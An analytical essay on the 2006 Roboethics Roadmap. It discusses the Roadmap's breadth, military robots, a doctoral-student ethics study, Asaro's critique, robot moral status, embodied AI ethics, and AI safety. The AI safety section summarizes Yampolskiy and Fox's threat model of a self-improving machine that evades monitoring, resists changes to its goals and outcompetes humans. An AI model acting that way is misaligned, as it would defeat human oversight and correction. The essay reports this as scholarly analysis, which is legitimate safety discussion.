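The Roadmap covered topics ranging from mining trucks to sex robots but rarely took sides, though even a non-binding document can do so. A reader could therefore object that the program was too broad and took too few positions. This objection is based more on the Roadmap's own text than on any published criticism of it. The opposite complaint, that the founders left out too much, appeared in the same journal issue as their 2006 paper.

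### Many topics, few decisions

The Roadmap's list of ethical issues includes privacy and freedom, but also animal welfare, "What is human?" and "What is science/knowledge?" Its entry on education and entertainment covers both robot kits for schools and sexual robots. Veruggio and the other contributors suggested, without giving evidence, that sexual robots could reduce the sexual exploitation of women and children. They also expected problems of intimacy and attachment. None of the entry's four recommendations mentions sexual robots.

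The pages on military robots are a more serious case. They cover humanoid soldiers, human soldiers with robotic exoskeletons, and intelligent weapons such as autonomous tanks. The contributors listed several benefits: tactical superiority, fewer deaths in the army that has the robots, better performance by augmented soldiers, and "unemotional behaviour, potentially more ethical than humans". They also warned that robots might not cope with the "unstructured complexity of a hostile scenario", that machine learning could make them unpredictable, and that it might be unclear who was liable for their crimes. People in teams of humans and robots might suffer psychologically or have trouble telling the two apart.

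The contributors never weighed these points against each other. A robot that behaves unpredictably and cannot make sense of a battlefield is unlikely to be more ethical than a soldier, however calm it is. They also counted only the lives saved on the side with the robots. In their introduction, they called the use of military robots against populations without such technology an urgent problem, but they left it out of the military list.

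They recommended public debate, more critical thinking among roboticists on military projects, and working groups on compliance with international rules. They did not say whether a robot may ever fire without a human's approval, so both supporters of autonomous tanks and those who wanted to ban them could have accepted the recommendations.

The founders replied that a first taxonomy should open questions, and that theirs was "preliminary and non exhaustive". That is a fair defense of a first release, but a taxonomy can also include positions, and Veruggio had some. In the interview he and Operto gave a few years later, he argued that only human beings should decide the fate of other human beings. He said that robots could not reliably tell enemies from bystanders, that no program is free of bugs, and that an enemy might hack the robots. He thought a robot's "license to kill" was too grave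 a matter for any one nation to decide, and he wanted a chapter on robots added to the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

Even then he did not call for a ban, though he predicted that others would campaign to "ban the killer robots". He also quoted advice from Ethicbots, a European research project, that humans need not approve every action of a robot in advance. This leaves it unclear whether a commander who launches a weapon that then picks its own target has made the decision that Veruggio wanted to reserve for humans.

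In the interview, Veruggio also described a method for reaching conclusions, which he credited to Tamburrini, Capurro and others. They would take a case, such as a robot assistant in the home, assess its technical risks, apply shared values such as dignity, and compare the results with existing rules. Veruggio concluded from this case that designers should guarantee that people can trace a robot's decisions. The human-centered approach could therefore produce duties for particular people, though the Roadmap mostly stopped before assigning them.

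### Did awareness spread?

The founders also wanted to make roboticists and the public more aware of ethical problems, and a list of open questions might do that. Battistuzzi, Grassi and Sgorbissa (2024), in *Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics*, looked at whether young roboticists notice such problems. They invited 29 first-year doctoral students at the University of Genoa, in the city where the program began, and 21 took part.

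Each student read an interactive story about a drone engineer who joins a rescue operation after an earthquake. The students' choices changed the plot, so not everyone reached every scene. At up to four points in the story, they read a short scene and wrote whether it raised an ethical concern, and why.

| Scene | Students who saw a concern | What they noticed |
|---|---|---|
| A company that funds the drone presses for trials in real rescues, though the drone still has faults | 20 of 21 | All 20 mentioned risk or safety; four mentioned the funder |
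| The engineer admits to having little experience with water landings | 9 of 13 | Three recognized the problem of deciding under uncertainty |
| The engineer has forgotten the spare generators and may borrow one from the firefighters | 2 of 5 | Nobody mentioned trust |
| The team films the disaster area, and the engineer seeks a press release about the drones | 19 of 21 | Ten repeated the scene's own point about privacy; seven objected to self-promotion |

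These figures may overstate the students' ability to notice ethical issues, because the researchers had explained what an ethical issue was and then asked whether each scene contained one. The study had no comparison group and did not test the roboethics program. Only three or four of the students had any previous training in ethics (the article's text and table differ), so the results do not show that such training fails.

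The students noticed the safety and privacy problems, which come up repeatedly in the Roadmap. Most missed the pressure from the funder, which is not in any of the Roadmap's eight lists of problems. The contributors sorted problems by type of robot, and a sponsor's influence does not belong to any type. Nothing suggests that the students had read the Roadmap, but a course that used it as a syllabus would have the same gap.

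### Asaro's case for a wider robot ethics

In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, Asaro (2006) distinguished three meanings of "ethics in robotics": the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, and the ethics of how people treat them. Roboethics, as the founders defined it, covers only the second, but Asaro wanted a single framework for all three. Asaro introduced the distinction with the example of a robot that receives conflicting orders from two people. The robot could obey its owner, the more powerful person, or whoever makes the more ethical request, but a designer has to build in some way of choosing.

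His reason was that responsibility is spread across what he called a "socio-technical system", the machine together with the people and organizations around it. The driver of an ordinary car takes most of the responsibility for using it safely, but the designers of an automated driver take over that responsibility. To work out who should answer for a crash, an investigator would need to know what the machine could decide, what its user could still control, and how carefully the designers had worked.

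Asaro also rejected a sharp line between tools and moral agents. A robot might first make choices that have moral weight, even if it makes them without thought. Its designers might later give it values or principles to reason with, and later still it might learn new ethical lessons. Full moral agency, which might require consciousness or the ability to feel pain, is at the far end of this scale. The Roadmap's contributors had set aside both machine consciousness and robots' "artificial ethics", but if Asaro is right, researchers can study how a robot should choose long before any robot is conscious.

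Asaro and the founders were closer on priorities than this suggests. He put preventing harm first and the moral status of robots second. He warned that people who called robots moral agents too early might use them to escape responsibility, a worry Veruggio could have shared. The founders might also have answered that a robot's built-in ethics is one of its designer's choices, so roboethics already covers it. The Roadmap does ask how far designers can go in "embodying ethics in a robot". Keeping the subjects apart also has some merit, since Capurro observed that debates sometimes confuse thinking ethically about robots with trying to make robots think ethically.

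Asaro is still more convincing on built-in ethics. The Roadmap said that military robots might be more ethical than humans, which is a claim about how robots would act. It could not assess that claim while leaving the ethics of robots' actions for later.

### The moral status of robots

How people should treat robots is a harder case because it depends partly on whether robots could have moral status, meaning that their interests would count for their own sake. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, noted that the early definitions of both machine ethics and roboethics left this question out, and suggested that this might explain why later writers so often complained that scholars had neglected it. Harris wrote for the Sentience Institute, partly for readers who want more research on AI rights.

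He searched 270 publications on the moral consideration of robots and AI. "Robot ethics" appeared in 33.7%, "machine ethics" in 25.9% and "roboethics" in 14.1%. Asaro's name appeared in 30 and Veruggio's in 21. Roboethics was therefore familiar to some of these writers, but less so than machine ethics.

The counts are a poor measure of the program's influence on robot ethics as a whole. Harris sampled writing on the subject that the founders had excluded, so a low figure is to be expected. He found the full text of only 270 of the 294 publications, and he did not check the results by hand, so a title in a list of references could count as a mention. Some of the later authors he discussed also used "roboethics" in a wider sense that would include moral status.

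The founders had a good practical reason to leave moral status out of one document, since they were writing about the robots of the next ten years. That is a weak reason to leave it out of the field. Veruggio had argued that roboticists should debate the ethics of their work before a disaster forced them to. Harris argues similarly for studying AI rights, because moral consideration for sentient AI may help to prevent suffering on a large scale and building an academic field is a step towards it. Anyone who accepts Veruggio's argument for starting early needs a reason not to apply it to moral status.

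### AI ethics and the robot's body

AI ethics, the study of the moral and social effects of AI systems, soon outgrew roboethics. Moon, Rismani and Van der Loos (2021), in *Ethics of Corporeal, Co-present Robots as Agents of Influence*, found that the number of publications mentioning AI ethics had risen more than elevenfold between 2015 and 2020. Some writers had begun to treat roboethics as a branch of AI ethics that dealt with "embodied AI", which Moon and colleagues thought was a mistake. They were not neutral outsiders, since Veruggio edited the journal section that published their article and had edited the 2011 special issue with Van der Loos.

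By their definitions, an AI system needs cognitive abilities such as learning, but not a body. A robot needs a body and has to share a physical space with people, but it may have very little AI. They therefore argue that a remotely operated robot can raise ethical problems unrelated to its intelligence.

Veruggio had claimed in the interview that a machine with a body influences the human mind more than a virtual creature does. Moon and colleagues reviewed experiments that bear on this:

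- **Presence:** People sometimes give an obviously wrong answer because everyone else in the room has given it. Researchers found that a group of robots could have the same effect, and a stronger one than virtual characters.
- **Touch:** People who watched a robot touch somebody's shoulder found it more trustworthy than a robot that did not, but also less appropriate.
- **Movement:** People working beside a robot arm slowed their own movements to match its rhythm. Moon and colleagues feared that a factory could use this effect to speed up its workers without their knowledge, though they knew of no real case.

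They also discussed how a company might make a robot look cute and babylike so that its owner keeps using it and gives it more data. These issues raise questions for designers that a software audit would miss, the first being whether to put a robot in the room at all.

Moon and colleagues acknowledged that earlier studies of physical and virtual agents had conflicting results. In one marketing experiment, a robot double of a person was no more persuasive than a video of that person. Moon and colleagues' opening example is also a poor test of physical presence. It describes civilians in Yemen who showed symptoms of trauma from living under drones, but people who fear an airstrike would presumably suffer under piloted aircraft too.

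Still, they were right that neither field contains the other. They wanted designers of robots that use AI to consider fairness, accountability and transparency as well as the effects of the robot's body. Roboethicists have also taken up problems usually associated with AI ethics. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (2022) treats fairness in robots' decisions as one aspect of roboethics. Operto had raised a related problem in the interview with Veruggio, warning that designers who give robots facial expressions and body language often draw on stereotypes of gender, race and class.

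### AI safety and what machines aim at

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including by pursuing aims that their makers did not intend. Like the Roadmap's contributors, they are concerned about whether learning machines will behave predictably and whether humans can control them. The Roadmap also lists the "reliability of the internal evaluation systems of robots" as a problem. A robot that misjudges its own actions could keep doing the wrong thing while rating it a success, which is close to what safety researchers fear.

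But the contributors did not pursue the point. They assumed that AI would lead a robot to "fulfill the missions required by the end-users", and the dangers they considered were mostly malfunction and misuse by ill-intentioned people. They proposed remedies, such as a limit on autonomy, that were the kind of thing standards committees decide.

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) argued that constraints of this kind would fail against a machine much more intelligent than the people who imposed them. They reasoned that a machine of roughly human ability could improve its own hardware and software until it was far more capable than people. It could then evade monitoring and would have no reason to fear punishment. It would also resist changes to its goals, because such changes would make it less likely to achieve its current ones. Unless those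 goals included human welfare, it would outcompete people for resources.

Yampolskiy and Fox concluded that engineers must give such a machine the right goals and make sure it keeps them as it improves. A single good value would not be enough, since a machine that maximized happiness might wire people's brains for constant pleasure. They accepted confining the machine in sealed hardware as a temporary measure.

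The disagreement depends on whether the machine can stop its operator from controlling it. The Roadmap offers only technical standards as an answer. These were sensible for the robots its contributors had in mind, which could not do this, but they are a poor safeguard against a machine that can get around them.

The contributors left such machines out by choice. Their bibliography includes early arguments about them, in Nick Bostrom's 2003 essay on the ethics of advanced AI and Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us".

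There is little sign of influence in the other direction. Yampolskiy and Fox cited Veruggio only for "roboethics", as one of eleven names for research on the ethics and safety of machines. They complained that the growth of this research "has not brought real progress", because most papers argued about which human school of ethics to build into machines. That fairly describes some machine ethics, but not the Roadmap, whose contributors summarized the schools without trying to choose one for robots.

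Other safety writers have discussed machine ethics. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) gives "Machine Ethics" and "Friendly AI" as the most common earlier names for the concepts behind AI safety. *Safetywashing* (2024), a critique of safety benchmarks, reviews arguments over whether machine ethics is a useful area of safety research. One argument is that whether people can embed values in an AI is a separate question from what those values should be. Both questions concern the machine's own conduct, which the founders of roboethics had deliberately left aside.

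Safety research does not make roboethics redundant, however. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the philosopher Fabio Fossa argued that a robot caregiver could feed a patient without physically hurting her and still act in ways that the people involved would consider immoral. Many of the Roadmap's concerns, such as dignity and emotional attachment, are about wrongs that a safe machine could commit or encourage.

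### How the ten-year limit has aged

The decade covered by the Roadmap ended in 2016. By early 2017, the IEEE's volunteers had written about superintelligence and the European Parliament had raised the idea of "electronic persons", both versions of questions that the Roadmap's contributors had called premature. Engineers and legislators took up these questions almost exactly when the decade ended, so ten years was a good limit for a single document.

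The contributors expected people to be living with autonomous robots "in a few years", which was too optimistic. In 2021, Moon and colleagues wrote that robots were still used to persuade people only in limited settings. The contributors' list of problems has held up better than this prediction, and researchers still cite it. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), a paper on social robots, cites Veruggio's conference version of the Roadmap.

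The ten-year limit rested on inferring the future from the robotics of 2006, and that method has held up least well. The contributors treated neural networks and language processing as techniques that would help robots carry out their users' missions. By 2026, general-purpose AI systems could plan and carry out long tasks without a robot body, and much of what a future robot can do will depend on them. A new roadmap with the same ten-year limit could still leave out robot consciousness, but it would have to address how a machine acquires its aims and whether people can correct them.
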